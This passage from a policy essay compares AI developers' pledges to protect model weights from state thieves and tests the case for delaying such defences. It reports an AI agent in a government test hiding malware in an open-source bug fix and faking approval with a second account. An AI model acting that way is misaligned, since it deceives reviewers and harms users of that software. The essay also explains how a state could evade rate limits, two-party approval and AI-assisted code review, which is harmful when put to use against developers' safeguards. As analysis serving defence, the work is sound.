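| Research acceleration | Has already sped up AI progress substantially | SL3 | A thief could build stronger models, but needs more than the weights |
| Research automation | Do all the work of any Google team that improves AI capabilities, at a similar cost | SL4 | A thief with enough computers could soon have far more powerful AI |

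Level 2+ is Google DeepMind's addition to RAND's scale. It builds on SL2 by adding protection against insiders and well-resourced non-state groups. The measures may include background checks, tests that simulate advanced attackers, and round-the-clock incident response staff. Only the last row includes a level meant to stop state operations.

Google DeepMind uses "SL4" to mean RAND's security goals for that level, not its list of measures. It discusses how to reach SL4 only in a footnote, where it suggests isolating the weights, securing data centres better, hardening the infrastructure and reducing the number of ways in. This is much less detailed than RAND's benchmark, but testers could still try to show that the goals have not been met.

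Google DeepMind has no counterpart to Anthropic's recommendation of roughly SL4 for models that help develop new weapons. Its only critical level for weapons concerns people with modest resources, who probably couldn't steal the weights themselves. But a more capable thief could pass the weights on to them, and Anthropic's exclusion of states from ASL-3 has the same gap.

The recommendation for cyber models is harder to justify. Google DeepMind accepts that well-resourced states might want such a model, but expects automated defence and social adaptation to limit the damage, and thinks stronger security would probably slow innovation too much. This is plausible if defenders have used the same model to fix their systems before the thief attacks. But a state could also use a stolen cyber model to attack AI developers, so weak protection for that model could undermine the SL4 protection that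 a later research model is supposed to get.

The two research thresholds are also less clear than they look. A model reaches the acceleration level only when it "has been used" to speed up AI progress substantially compared with historical rates. Google DeepMind can confirm that only in retrospect, after the weights have been worth stealing for some time. It recommends SL3 rather than SL4 for this level because it expects the acceleration to come from whole systems of models and workflows, which would make the weights alone less valuable. That reasoning is fair for a criminal gang, but a government with access to a competent AI company could build the workflows itself.

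In the automation threshold, "any team" could mean at least one team or every team, and a model might automate a small data-cleaning group years before it could replace the people who design new architectures. The cost condition excludes a model that does the work at ten times the cost of human researchers, but a government short of good researchers might gladly pay that much. Such a model could attract a serious theft attempt before Google DeepMind's framework calls for SL4.

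### Recommendation or commitment

Google DeepMind describes each security level as the minimum that the whole field should apply to models with the corresponding capability. It adds that the frontier AI field "as a whole" must take on SL4. The company states its own requirements in a separate passage on when it will accept the risk of continuing to develop or deploy a model.

Reaching the recommended security level is one way to satisfy that passage. Google DeepMind may also judge its security adequate for other reasons, such as that its existing protections match those other companies apply to similar models. Or it may decide that the benefits of publishing the weights outweigh the risks.

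If three companies each had SL3 security and a model that could automate AI research, a rule like this would let each company cite the other two as evidence that SL3 was enough, and none would have to improve. The provision for open release makes sense for weaker models, because nobody needs to guard files that anyone may download. Google DeepMind seems unlikely to use it for a model whose theft it thinks could be catastrophic, but the text would allow it.

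Google DeepMind stresses adoption across the whole field because, it says, its recommendations have "limited social utility" unless everyone follows them. This is partly right, because a state that wants a capability can steal it from whichever company protects it least. But that is only possible when several companies have the capability. The first developer to automate its research has the only weights of that kind, so a state cannot steal them from a less careful rival. Following the recommendations alone is most useful then, and it stays useful while the developer keeps its lead.

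Google DeepMind's security condition is broader than the word "recommend" suggests, because it applies to further development as well as to release. The company requires its deployment safeguards only for external use and, for some risks, for hazardous internal use. It also notes that its actual security may often exceed the recommended levels.

The framework is weaker on timing and checking. Google DeepMind may decide on the specific protections only when a model reaches the threshold. It sets "alert thresholds" to give itself notice, but these come only marginally earlier, which is far too late to start work on a secure data centre. The framework also requires a safety case (a reviewable argument that the risk is acceptable) for deployment safeguards but not for security. Testers try to break into Google's infrastructure, and the company says it improves its defences in response. But no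 outsider has to agree that the defences are adequate for a given model, and Google DeepMind does not commit to publishing the test results.

### OpenAI's High and Critical levels

OpenAI issued version 2 of its *Preparedness Framework* (2025) on 15 April 2025. Its *Frontier Governance Framework*, which followed in May 2026, explains how the company's practices fit Californian and European rules. It did not replace the Preparedness Framework, which OpenAI (2026) called "the foundation" of its approach to the most serious risks. In August 2026, Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported that OpenAI was rewriting the Preparedness Framework because models were approaching or reaching its critical thresholds. OpenAI does not appear to have published the new version yet.

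The framework has two thresholds, High and Critical, in each of three areas.

| Area | High | Critical |
|---|---|---|
| Biology and chemistry | Meaningfully helps novices create known threats | Enables an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, or completes the production of a biological threat by itself using laboratory tools |
| Cybersecurity | Automates attacks on reasonably well-defended targets, or the discovery and use of valuable flaws | Finds and exploits unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems without human help, or devises and carries out new kinds of attack from a general goal |
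| AI self-improvement | Is worth as much as a strong mid-career engineer assisting every OpenAI researcher | Outperforms human research scientists, or produces a new generation of models in a fifth of the time needed in 2024, for several months |
| Security required | A list of controls | Not specified; OpenAI halts further development until it is |

OpenAI's High controls are sensible and fairly detailed. Staff must use multi-factor authentication and devices that meet a security baseline, and can access only what their jobs require. More than one person must approve changes to critical infrastructure. OpenAI also requires encryption, vetting of suppliers, constant monitoring, simulated attacks and regular outside audits. It aligns the controls with general standards such as ISO 27001 and FedRAMP, the US government's scheme for approving cloud services.

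The list doesn't specify which attackers the measures are meant to stop. OpenAI refers to "external and internal adversaries", which covers everyone from amateurs to foreign intelligence agencies, and it doesn't use RAND's levels. The list includes a requirement for managed laptops, but OpenAI doesn't state whether it expects to stop an OC4 operation, or even an OC3 one. It is also unclear how binding the list is, because OpenAI introduces the whole appendix as illustrative but writes in the security section that it "will require" these practices.

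OpenAI requires security at the High level of self-improvement, where a model is only a good assistant, to prepare for the Critical level. It says Critical self-improvement will need large investments in safety research, operations and security, and it wants to have made "significant progress" on them by the earlier milestone. This is one of the few cases of a developer building lead time into its thresholds. However, OpenAI doesn't define significant progress, and the only firm requirement at that milestone is the ordinary High list.

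### The halt at Critical

For all three Critical thresholds, OpenAI commits to "halt further development" until it has specified safeguards and security controls that would meet a Critical standard. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a commentary on the 2025 text, noted that the company had not yet worked out its response to Critical capabilities. OpenAI expected to update the framework before any of its models reached a Critical threshold. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* announced the first model to reach one, in cybersecurity, on 1 September 2026, apparently before any such update.

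A promise to stop is valuable, though it protects less against theft than it seems to. Neither Google DeepMind nor Anthropic now makes an equally direct promise about security against states.

OpenAI can end the halt once it has *specified* the controls. Read literally, this would let it resume as soon as it had written the standard, before building anything. But the framework also requires safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risks of a Critical model during development. Together, the two passages suggest that OpenAI must first write the standard and then meet it. OpenAI still decides what the standard contains and what counts as sufficient.

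If testing shows that a model is Critical, halting its development also doesn't protect the existing weights, which a thief can use without further training. The framework doesn't require OpenAI to delete the weights or move them to an isolated network during the halt. A halt to "further development" also doesn't clearly prevent OpenAI from using the model for research, the most valuable use of a model that has passed the self-improvement threshold.

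OpenAI could avoid some of this by acting early. Its framework supports this by requiring additional protections during development for models that it forecasts will reach Critical, as well as for those that already have. But OpenAI commits to starting work on safeguards when a system "appears likely" to cross a threshold. That may leave enough time to train a misuse filter, but is unlikely to leave enough to vet hundreds of employees or replace the hardware in a data centre.

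The tests may also detect Critical capability late. One of the two signs of Critical self-improvement is that a generation of progress takes a fifth of the time it took in 2024, "sustainably for several months". OpenAI's example is four weeks for a step that used to take about twenty. If "several months" means three, OpenAI would have produced about three new generations of models before this sign was met, and each would have been worth stealing. The other sign, an AI research scientist better than any human, should appear sooner, but OpenAI does not say in the framework how it would measure this.

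A more technical problem is that OpenAI's tests may assume an attacker with less access than a thief would have. OpenAI tries to measure what a determined adversary could get out of a model, but it adjusts its tests to the access it expects people to have. For example, it would fine-tune a model (train it further on a chosen task) if it planned to release the weights. A thief would have the same access as someone using a released model. If OpenAI doesn't fine-tune a model because it plans to keep the weights private, it may underestimate what the model could do once stolen, which is what matters when deciding how hard to protect it.

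OpenAI's chief executive, or someone the chief executive designates, makes the final decision. A Safety Advisory Group of OpenAI staff makes recommendations, but the leadership can decide without it. A board committee can review decisions, and the board can reverse them. Outside auditors have a defined role in checking the High controls, and OpenAI promises to publish summaries of their findings, but auditors have nothing to check yet for the Critical controls.

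### When a rival does less

OpenAI's framework, like Google DeepMind's, takes other developers' behaviour into account, but under stricter conditions. If another company develops or releases a model with High or Critical capability in some area without comparable safeguards, OpenAI may lower its own requirements in that area. It must first rigorously confirm that this has happened and judge that lowering them would not meaningfully increase the overall risk. It must also acknowledge the change publicly, keep its safeguards more protective than the other company's, and share information to show that they are.

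Google DeepMind only needs to match the security of comparable models, and doesn't have to announce that it is relying on the comparison. If both companies relaxed their security for the same reason, the public would probably hear about OpenAI's decision but might never hear about Google DeepMind's.

Both provisions are hard to apply to theft because a company can't inspect the network where a competitor keeps its weights. Anyone can test a rival's chatbot for dangerous advice, but to judge a rival's security, a company would have to rely on the rival's published claims, gossip between employees, or news of a breach. OpenAI's requirement of rigorous confirmation is therefore hard to meet for security, which is probably a good thing. Google DeepMind's test is much easier to satisfy because Google DeepMind itself decides what counts as "adequate".

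The case for such provisions is stronger once a rival has actually lost an equivalent model or published its weights, because a foreign government that already has the capability gains little by stealing it again. But the models must be equivalent, since even a few months' lead may matter in AI research. The case is also weaker if one intelligence service has stolen the rival's model and kept it secret, because protecting equivalent models still keeps every other government from getting one.

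### Microsoft, G42, Meta, Amazon and xAI

METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* counted twelve developers with published policies while Anthropic's version 2.2 was in force. Five of the other developers' policies show the range of wording on security. These date from 2025, and the companies may have revised them since.

G42, an AI company in Abu Dhabi, came closest to an explicit pledge to protect model weights from states. Its framework included a security level strong enough to resist concerted attempts to steal the weights with support from state programmes. G42 did not match this level to a RAND level, so "support from state programmes" might mean a few purchased hacking tools or a thousand-person campaign. If G42 could not reach the security level that a model needed, it would pause further development of that model's capabilities.

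Microsoft reserved its strongest protections for models with a "critical" level of risk. This commitment is a clear example of a deferred pledge, because the company acknowledged that security practices would have to mature before they could protect such models. It expected the eventual requirements to include tamper-resistant workstations and physical limits on how fast data can leave the machines holding the weights, a measure that also appears in RAND's SL4 benchmark. Microsoft said it would pause development and deployment if it found a risk it could not sufficiently mitigate.

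Meta promised to stop developing a model that reached its critical threshold, restrict access to a few experts, and protect it from theft as far as was technically feasible and "commercially practicable". Limiting the promise to what is technically feasible is reasonable, but "commercially practicable" lets Meta weigh security against its business interests at the tier where a theft would be worst. Supervising every employee's access and fully isolating the network would slow any AI laboratory considerably, so a company could honestly call both commercially impracticable. The strongest defences are also the most disruptive, so they are the first ones Meta could drop on commercial grounds.

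Amazon committed to measures against unauthorised access to the weights of models that crossed its capability thresholds, one of which covered the automation of AI research. It did not specify which attackers the measures should stop. Its main sanction was to not deploy such a model without appropriate safeguards, but this would not prevent a spy from stealing the weights.

xAI's text contained no deferred tier against states. The company stated that its security was already sufficient to prevent theft by a motivated non-state actor. This promises less than the others, but it has the advantage of being about the present, so that an outside tester could in principle check it straight away.

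### The six parts side by side

The table compares the top tiers using the six parts of a pledge. It omits xAI, whose standard did not depend on a future threshold.

| Developer and version | Trigger | Attacker named | Standard | Date | Checker | Consequence of falling short |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, version 3.4 (2026) | New weapons; automated or greatly accelerated AI research | Top-tier states and insiders, in the recommendation | Roughly SL4, as a recommendation | None in the policy | Outside review of some Risk Reports | An explanation in a Risk Report |
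| Google DeepMind, version 3.1 (2026) | Full automation of a research team's work at similar cost | Leading states, through the reference to RAND | SL4, as a recommendation | None; measures may follow the threshold | Internal bodies | Risk not acceptable, unless judged adequate on other grounds |
| OpenAI, version 2 (2025) | Critical capability in biology and chemistry, cyber or self-improvement | None beyond internal and external adversaries | Not specified | Before development continues | Internal group, chief executive and board | Halt to further development |
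| Microsoft (2025) | Critical risk in a tracked capability | None for the top tier | Highest safeguards, still to mature | None | Mainly the company | Pause in development and deployment |
| G42 (2025) | Higher levels of dangerous capability | Thieves with state support | Resist concerted attempts | None | Mainly the company | Pause in capability development |
| Meta (2025) | Model that would uniquely enable a catastrophic scenario | None | What is feasible and commercially practicable | On reaching the threshold | Mainly the company | Development stops at the threshold in any case |
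| Amazon (2025) | Critical capability, including automated AI research | None | Measures against unauthorised access | Before deployment | Mainly the company | No deployment |

In almost every framework, the trigger is the best-developed part. This is natural, because developers already test their models' abilities before release, and describing a capability they don't yet have demands little of them. The frameworks describe the attacker and the standard much less completely. None of the seven developers gives a calendar date for its top tier, and none gives an outsider the power to decide that its defences against states are inadequate.

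None of the largest developers both commits to a specific security level and promises to stop if it falls short. This is not surprising, because a company that did so would be accepting that a failed test could shut down its most important project. Anthropic and Google DeepMind name SL4, which outsiders could test them against, but they present it as a recommendation and don't promise to stop without it. OpenAI, Microsoft and Meta promise to stop, but don't name a level that they must reach. Only G42 combined a description of state attackers with a promise to pause, and its description was loose.

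Some vagueness is justified, because a detailed public account of a company's defences would help attackers. OpenAI gave this reason in its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) for publishing only a summary of its internal report on safeguards. But most of what these pledges leave out could be published safely. An intelligence service would learn almost nothing useful from knowing that a developer intends to withstand OC4 operations by June 2028, or that former government hackers will test whether it can. Google DeepMind has already published a target level for its most dangerous models, and OpenAI has promised a halt. Either company could adopt the other's commitment without revealing anything about its network.

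## The argument for waiting until models are more capable

Nearly all of these developers put off defending against states, and they have reasons for it. The reasons are scattered across several policies, but together they make an argument with five premises:

1. A model below the capability threshold adds little danger in a state's hands.
2. The developer will recognise the threshold before a model reaches it.
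3. The developer can install the defences between that warning and the threshold.
4. Installing them earlier would cost more in slowed research than it would save.
5. One developer's defences achieve little while its rivals stay exposed.

Waiting is both safe and sensible only if the first four all hold. If each has an 80 percent chance of holding, given that the ones before it hold, the chance that all four hold is about 41 percent. The fifth is a separate argument that a developer could still use if one of the others failed.

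### What a state gains from a weaker model

The first premise is most convincing for weapons, since a government with its own weapons scientists has little to learn from a weak model. A state can also get a fairly good model without stealing one, by renting access under a false name or downloading a free model. In the commentary *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a security blogger rated the freely available GLM 5.3 as equal in capability to Anthropic's Mythos 5. If that is right, a state would gain little by stealing Mythos 5.

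But thresholds cover only the dangers a developer has chosen to list. Anthropic's policy has no threshold for hacking, the ability most obviously useful to intelligence services. According to the same commentary, Anthropic nevertheless offers Mythos 5 only by invitation because of its hacking ability. The public gets Fable 5, which has identical weights and more filters. Anyone who stole Fable 5's weights would therefore have the model that Anthropic was unwilling to release to the public.

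The UK's AI Security Institute, a government testing body, has tested several such models without their normal safeguards. It ran one challenge 122 times with access to the live internet, and in ten of those runs models took a total of 19 actions against real targets, 17 of them by Mythos 5. In the most serious case, an AI agent tried to hide malware in a genuine bug fix for open-source software and used a second account to fake approval for the change. An intelligence service using these models would direct such attacks deliberately.

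Foreign users have also found uses for weaker models. Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic's Claude misuse report*, described cases of spying, weapons software and distillation with links to China, Russia, Iran and Yemen. The cases in Anthropic's *Threat intelligence report* (2026) date from December 2025 to August 2026 and involve its Haiku, Sonnet and Opus models, which are less capable than Mythos. These users had to get past filters and risked losing their accounts. Someone who stole the weights would face neither problem.

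Even for weapons, a model below the threshold can be dangerous. Anthropic's threshold for new weapons now requires that a model be able to replace scarce experts. Anthropic found in August that its models may significantly help the relevant attackers without meeting that threshold, The Next Web reported in *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*.

Another objection is that the thief can keep training a stolen model. Suppose a state steals a model that is one year of progress ahead of its own best model and one year short of the threshold, both measured at the leading developer's pace. If the state has fewer chips and works at half that pace, it would need four years to reach the threshold from its own model, but only two from the stolen one.

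In general, the theft saves *g/s* years, where *g* is the gap between the two models in years of the leader's progress and *s* is the thief's speed as a fraction of the leader's. The time saved doesn't depend on how far the stolen model is below the threshold.

A defender of the premise can reply that a state that steals the weights still lacks the training data and the people who built the model, so it would lose some of the saved time working out how to improve the model. The harm would also come later, which gives everyone else time to prepare. But in the example the leading developer reaches the threshold after one year, so the theft cuts its lead over the state from three years to one. The premise holds up fairly well for states with advanced weapons programmes, but poorly for hacking and for AI research.

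### Recognising the threshold in time

The second premise relies on developers' tests of their major models to give early notice. Anthropic designed its research threshold with early notice in mind. One way to meet the threshold is for automation to double the pace of AI progress. Anthropic called this doubling "a potential early warning" in its August Risk Report, as quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Risk Report* (2026). The danger it has in mind is that effective scale, which combines computing power with the efficiency of algorithms, could grow between a thousandfold and ten-billionfold within a year.

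An example in Anthropic's policy gives a rough idea of how early the warning comes. If effective scale normally grows 9-fold in a year, doubling the pace would fit two years of progress into one, for an 81-fold increase. A thousandfold increase in one year would equal a little over three years of normal progress, and a ten-billionfold increase would equal about ten and a half. The warning therefore comes at twice the normal pace, and the danger begins at about three times. That leaves some margin, but it could disappear quickly if each acceleration helps to produce the next.

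The tests have become less informative as models have improved. In 2024 Anthropic said that it could not confidently predict how large a buffer it needed below a threshold. It thought this posed little risk while capabilities rose fairly smoothly with scale, but that it might need such predictions later.

On 10 February 2026, Anthropic reported that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed AI R&D-4, the lower of its two research thresholds at the time. But it said that confidently ruling the threshold out was "becoming increasingly difficult" and took more subjective judgement than it would like. A mistake would not have weakened its security much, since AI R&D-4 called only for ASL-3, but Anthropic would have had to rely on the same kind of judgement to detect the higher threshold, which called for ASL-4.

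In April Anthropic ruled out automated research for Claude Mythos Preview with less confidence than for any earlier model, according to *Section 2*, hugobowne's summary of the model's system card. By August, the company wrote, its most concrete evaluations could "no longer capture increases in models' capabilities", as Axios reported in *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"*. Once a model solves nearly every task in a test, a much better model gets about the same score.

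Anthropic also had a harder test, CoBench, which measures how often a model can find the root cause of problems that the company's staff had already solved. Mowshowitz reported that Model 2, which Anthropic uses internally and doesn't plan to release, scored 62.8 percent, compared with 54.8 percent for Mythos Preview. Anthropic thought that a model able to replace its research staff would score about 85 percent, so on this measure the threshold still looked some way off. Less than three months later, Anthropic told investors that it had met the threshold. It based this on the pace of progress and the models it expected to build, neither of which CoBench measures.

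The uncertainty persisted after outside review. METR thought it plausible that the mid-July models had already crossed the threshold, in which case Anthropic declared the crossing almost four months late. The reviewers for METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) had extensive access to private data, but much of the evidence that Anthropic kept out of the published version had several plausible interpretations. Researchers at both organisations remained significantly uncertain about how to combine the evidence.

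Any deferred pledge of expensive protection also gives the developer a reason to interpret unclear evidence in its own favour. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, by Williams and Freund, lists this incentive among the company's reasons for rewriting its policy. Under the old version, declaring that a model had reached a threshold would have triggered very costly protections or even a pause, so Anthropic had a reason not to declare it.

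A developer can deal with much of this by acting as if a model has crossed the threshold whenever it can't rule that out. OpenAI did something similar in August 2026, when it slowed the release of its Astra model because it could not rule out critical hacking ability. Anthropic responded to its doubts in February by publishing a report on the risk of sabotage by Opus 4.6, although it had concluded that the model was below the threshold. Such caution works when the precaution takes little effort or is ready to use. A company can write a report in weeks and postpone a launch in an afternoon, but it can't produce SL4 security on the day it becomes unsure.

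### Warning time and lead time

The third premise is true only if a simple condition holds:

> warning time > lead time + time to find and remove existing intruders

Warning time runs from when the developer starts work on the defences to when the first model past the threshold exists, which may be months before any release. If the developer spends half a year discussing a warning before starting work, it has half a year less to build the defences.

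The best evidence for the premise is that Anthropic has met such a deadline before. In its Frontier Safety Roadmap, Anthropic credits its earlier policy with getting many departments to work together on the ASL-3 protections. But ASL-3 consisted largely of measures security engineers already knew how to install, whereas in 2023 Anthropic expected ASL-4 to need new research and years of planning.

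On the roadmap's own dates, AI that can automate top-level research could arrive several months before Anthropic meets its main security goal. In the version of 19 October 2026, Anthropic thought that such AI could plausibly arrive "as soon as early 2027", and it expected to have met most of its goals by then. But the target date for the main security goal, a strong majority of a long list of improvements, was 1 July 2027. Three weeks after that version, and almost eight months before the security target, Anthropic found that it had met the threshold. Because the finding relied partly on expected models, the most dangerous ones may not exist yet, and some of those eight months may still be warning time. Even so, Anthropic describes the goal as major hardening and does not claim that it amounts to SL4.

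OpenAI gave even less public warning. In mid-August it said it could not rule out that Astra had critical hacking ability, and on 1 September it announced that the model had reached that threshold. OpenAI may well have known more and started preparing earlier, but outsiders had less than three weeks' notice, too little time to hire a security team, let alone build a secure data centre.

The last term in the condition, existing intruders, is easy to overlook. Suppose a foreign intelligence service breaks into a developer's network through a supplier in 2026 and gains control of the system that builds the developer's software, but steals nothing yet. In 2027 the developer receives its warning and starts building an isolated network for the weights, using software from that same system. When the network opens in 2029, every new defence works as designed, but the intruder's code is already running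 inside because the developer installed it with the rest of the software.

If an intruder can stay hidden for three years, the developer must either keep such intruders out for the three years before the new defences go live or find all of them. Either way, it needs some protection against states well before the threshold, but the argument for waiting was supposed to show that such early protection is unnecessary.

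The developer can reduce this problem by building the new network from clean hardware and independently checked software. Some controls also work no matter when an intruder got in. For example, at a limit of one megabit per second, copying a terabyte off the network takes about three months. Anthropic already lists limits on outgoing data among its ASL-3 controls. A recruited employee is harder to deal with, because the company can't replace its whole staff, and the spy will have several years of good performance reviews by the time stricter vetting begins.

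### The price of starting early

The fourth premise is plausible. Researchers get less done when they need a colleague's approval to access the weights or work on a network with no internet connection. Some of that lost work would be safety research. A developer that builds defenses too early may also build the wrong ones, as Anthropic might have done if it had followed its 2023 sketch of ASL-4 exactly.

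Suppose that state-level security slows research by 20 percent, and that a developer installs it two years before the threshold instead of at the threshold. The developer loses 0.4 years of progress, or about five months. In the earlier example, a successful theft saved the state two years. If early security reduces the chance of theft in that period from 50 percent to 5 percent, it cuts the state's expected gain by 0.45 × 2 = 0.9 years, or about eleven months. On these rough numbers, a developer that cares about its lead over the state is clearly better off starting early.

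If the chance of theft was only 15 percent to begin with, the expected benefit falls to a little over two months, and waiting is better. Under these assumptions, the chance of theft must fall by 20 points to break even. The premise is therefore acceptable if spies are unlikely to succeed before the threshold, but not if their odds are close to even. Nobody outside the intelligence services has good evidence for either estimate.

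The size of the slowdown is easier to measure. In October 2026 Anthropic reported that it had built a prototype of its main workflows under "extreme security practices". Most of the effort went into running real workloads in prototype environments to measure the lost productivity, but the company did not give a figure in its update. If the slowdown were 5 percent instead of 20, the break-even point in the example would fall from 20 points to 5.

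The premise also fails to separate the burden of building the defences from the burden of working under them. Constructing a secure building elsewhere doesn't slow researchers down. A developer could vet suppliers, design the isolated network and order the hardware years in advance, and delay only the restrictions that interfere with daily work. This would cost money but take little research time, and it would shorten the lead time that remains after the warning. Anthropic has done some of this. It looked for the systems that would take longest to change, listed the controls it would need, and began to install them.

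Waiting also does not avoid the slowdown, since the pledge requires the same restrictions later. By then each month of research will be worth more. If AI has doubled the pace of progress, a 20 percent slowdown will prevent twice as much progress per month as it would have before, and managers will be under more pressure to grant exceptions.

The most plausible argument for waiting is that AI will make the defences easier to build. Companies are already using Mythos 5 to secure critical software through Anthropic's Project Glasswing, and better models might check an entire operating system for flaws. A developer that waits a year might get the same security for half the effort. This is a reason to postpone work that AI will soon do better, such as finding bugs, but not construction or staff vetting, because much of the time they take has little to do with intelligence.

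### Rivals with weaker security

The fifth premise was Anthropic's main justification for its 2026 rewrite. Anthropic reasoned that the overall risk from AI depends on what every developer does. If one paused to put protections in place while the rest carried on, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the one that paused would lose its ability to do safety research. Anthropic said this situation had not yet arisen but looked likely enough to prepare for.

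That reasoning is about pausing. For theft, the argument rests on a calculation about the weakest target. Suppose that three developers have equally capable models and that each has a 50 percent chance of losing its weights to a state over two years. If the thefts are independent, the chance that a state steals at least one model is

> 1 − 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 87.5 percent.

If one developer then spends heavily and cuts its own risk to 5 percent, the total becomes

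> 1 − 0.95 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 76.25 percent.

The developer has cut its own risk by nine-tenths, but the overall risk has fallen by only 11 percentage points. The real reduction could be smaller, because a state that has trouble stealing from one developer can shift its effort to the others. If that raises each rival's risk to 60 percent, the overall risk goes back up to about 85 percent.

However, the first developer's upgrade looks like poor value mainly because it comes first, and it makes the next developer's upgrade more valuable. If a second developer also cuts its risk to 5 percent while the third stays at 50, the total risk falls to 55 percent, and if all three upgrade, it falls to 14 percent. Each upgrade nearly doubles the chance that every model stays safe, from 12.5 percent to 24, then 45, then 86.

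The result depends even more on the assumption that the developers' models are equally capable. The table shows how the result changes when one developer is ahead. Each percentage is the chance that a state steals a model at the leader's original level within the two years, assuming that the risk is spread evenly over time and that rivals who catch up do so after one year.

| Situation | Leader keeps its 50% risk | Leader cuts its risk to 5% | Reduction |
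|---|---|---|---|
| All three are equal throughout | 87.5% | 76.25% | 11.25 points |
| Leader is one year ahead | 75% | 52.5% | 22.5 points |
| Leader stays ahead throughout | 50% | 5% | 45 points |

The same spending achieves four times as much when the developer stays ahead as when all three are equal, so the premise is weakest for a developer with a clear lead.

In its policy's appendix on competitors, Anthropic promises to act differently if it has, or is about to have, a model past the research threshold and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one. It will then require a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, along the lines of its recommendations to the industry, and will delay development until it has that argument or no longer believes it has a significant lead. Those recommendations include roughly SL4, so this is the closest Anthropic now comes to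 committing to state-level security.

Anthropic's second promise is that if every competitor at that level has strong protections, it will match them, delaying its own work if necessary. Neither promise covers a close race in which some rivals have weak security. That case is the first row of the table and probably the most likely.

After the announcement to investors in November, the promise that applies if Anthropic is in the lead seems to depend mainly on what Anthropic knows about its rivals. Clear evidence about them is hard to get because companies keep their best models to themselves. The public learned about Model 2 only because Anthropic described it. A rival might have a similar model and not mention it, and when there is doubt, the wording of the promise favours carrying on.

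Williams and Freund agree that the collective problem is real, but argue that if only common rules can solve it, Anthropic should be campaigning for those rules harder than it was in early 2026. They also point out that Anthropic's old policy set high future protections by default and let the company lower them if its rivals did less. The new policy sets lower protections by default, and the company raises them if its rivals do more or if it has a clear lead. If every developer adopts the new approach, they can all wait for each other indefinitely.

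Anthropic's *Advanced AI Framework* (June 2026) proposes legal obligations for companies that train models with more than 10²⁵ computing operations and either earn over $500 million a year from AI or spend over $1 billion a year on AI research and development. A law with that scope could cover all three developers in the example. If it also required security against state attackers, it would cut the total risk from 87.5 percent to 14 percent without any developer having to go first.

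Even where the fifth premise is sound, it doesn't support waiting for a capability threshold. As long as rivals stay exposed, a developer has the same excuse to delay after its model crosses the threshold as it had before. A developer that accepts the premise has a reason to promise state-level security once its rivals have it, but no reason to promise it at a particular level of capability.

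## How far present security is from stopping states

A developer that waits for a capability threshold before strengthening its security will have to build on whatever defences it has at that point. Anthropic has described its current security in some detail and says it does not protect against a government that specifically targets the company. Security reviews reported in December 2026 suggest that OpenAI's security is at about the same level.

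### The ASL-3 controls

Anthropic switched on its ASL-3 protections for Claude Opus 4 in May 2025 as a precaution, before it had determined whether the model needed them. It reported adding more than 100 security controls to those it already used for weaker models. It had considered six parts of an attack. Four are ways to get in, through employees' devices, suppliers and their software, offices and staff (by burglary or coercion), or cloud systems. The other two are the later steps of expanding limited access and then getting the data out.

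Like the policy behind them, the controls are meant to stop attackers ranging from activists to state groups that attack indiscriminately. They also exclude the same employees with access to the weights. Anthropic was blunter about states here than in the policy, which excluded only state programmes that specifically target the company. Here it put "nation-state attackers" out of scope, along with anyone at the level of an advanced persistent threat, the industry's term for a skilled group that gets into a network and stays there.

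Anthropic singled out four controls, and each leaves a state something to try.

| Control | How it works | What a state could still try |
|---|---|---|
| Limits on outgoing data | Restrict how fast data can leave the systems that hold the weights | Copy slowly, or carry out a drive |
| Two-party control | An employee who needs the weights uses a physical key, gives a reason and gets a second person's approval, which soon expires | Recruit both people, or take over the software that handles approvals |
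| Approved software only | Staff computers refuse to run programs that aren't on a list | Exploit an unknown flaw in a program on the list |
| Checks on code changes | Authors sign their changes, and some changes need extra reviewers | Hide a flaw that reviewers miss, or corrupt a supplier's code before it arrives |

These are sensible controls, and Anthropic never claimed to have built them to stop states. It said the software list and a detection program had together blocked "less sophisticated malware". The code checks are vulnerable because Anthropic, to keep its engineers working quickly, has Claude help review routine changes. An attacker can also buy access to Claude and practise until a hidden flaw gets past it.

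A patient attacker would also look for gaps in the controls. Anthropic listed "resolving and reducing exceptions and bypasses" among its next tasks, so its controls still had some exceptions in May 2025.

Anthropic had 5.2 percent of its staff in security and related jobs, near the bottom of the 5 to 10 percent range it had expected to need. At that share, a company of 2,000 people would have 104 people in these jobs, about as many as RAND assigns to one standard state operation. They would have to protect customers' data and everything else as well as the weights.

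Outside auditors examined an early design of the controls and suggested important changes, and Anthropic hires expert attackers to test its defences. Readers can learn a good deal about what Anthropic installed but very little about how well it works, because Anthropic did not publish how far those attackers got.

### What a limit on outgoing data achieves

The limit on outgoing data makes use of the one property of weights that helps the defender, which is their size. The time a thief needs is

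> copying time = size of the weights ÷ rate at which data can leave

Copying one terabyte (a trillion bytes) at one megabyte (a million bytes) per second takes a million seconds, or about 11.6 days. These figures are illustrative, because Anthropic gave neither its limit on transfer speed nor the size of its models. A thief can also shrink the weights first by rounding the numbers, for example from 16 bits each to 4, which usually reduces a model's ability only slightly.

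| Rate | One terabyte | The same weights at a quarter of the size |
|---|---|---|
| 100 megabytes per second | 2.8 hours | 42 minutes |
| 10 megabytes per second | 28 hours | 7 hours |
| 1 megabyte per second | 11.6 days | 2.9 days |
| 100 kilobytes per second | 116 days | 29 days |
| 10 kilobytes per second | 3.2 years | 9.5 months |

The limit only delays the theft, giving defenders 11.6 days (or 2.9) to notice the copying and cut the connection. In 2025 Anthropic called its version preliminary and experimental. It expected to lower the limits over time until even a thief who had already broken into much of its network could hardly finish before its staff noticed.

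Eleven days may be plenty against a criminal gang in a hurry, but a state can copy more slowly than the limit allows. If the alarm is triggered by traffic close to one megabyte per second, an intelligence service can copy at a tenth of that rate and finish in under four months, which is short for a state intrusion.

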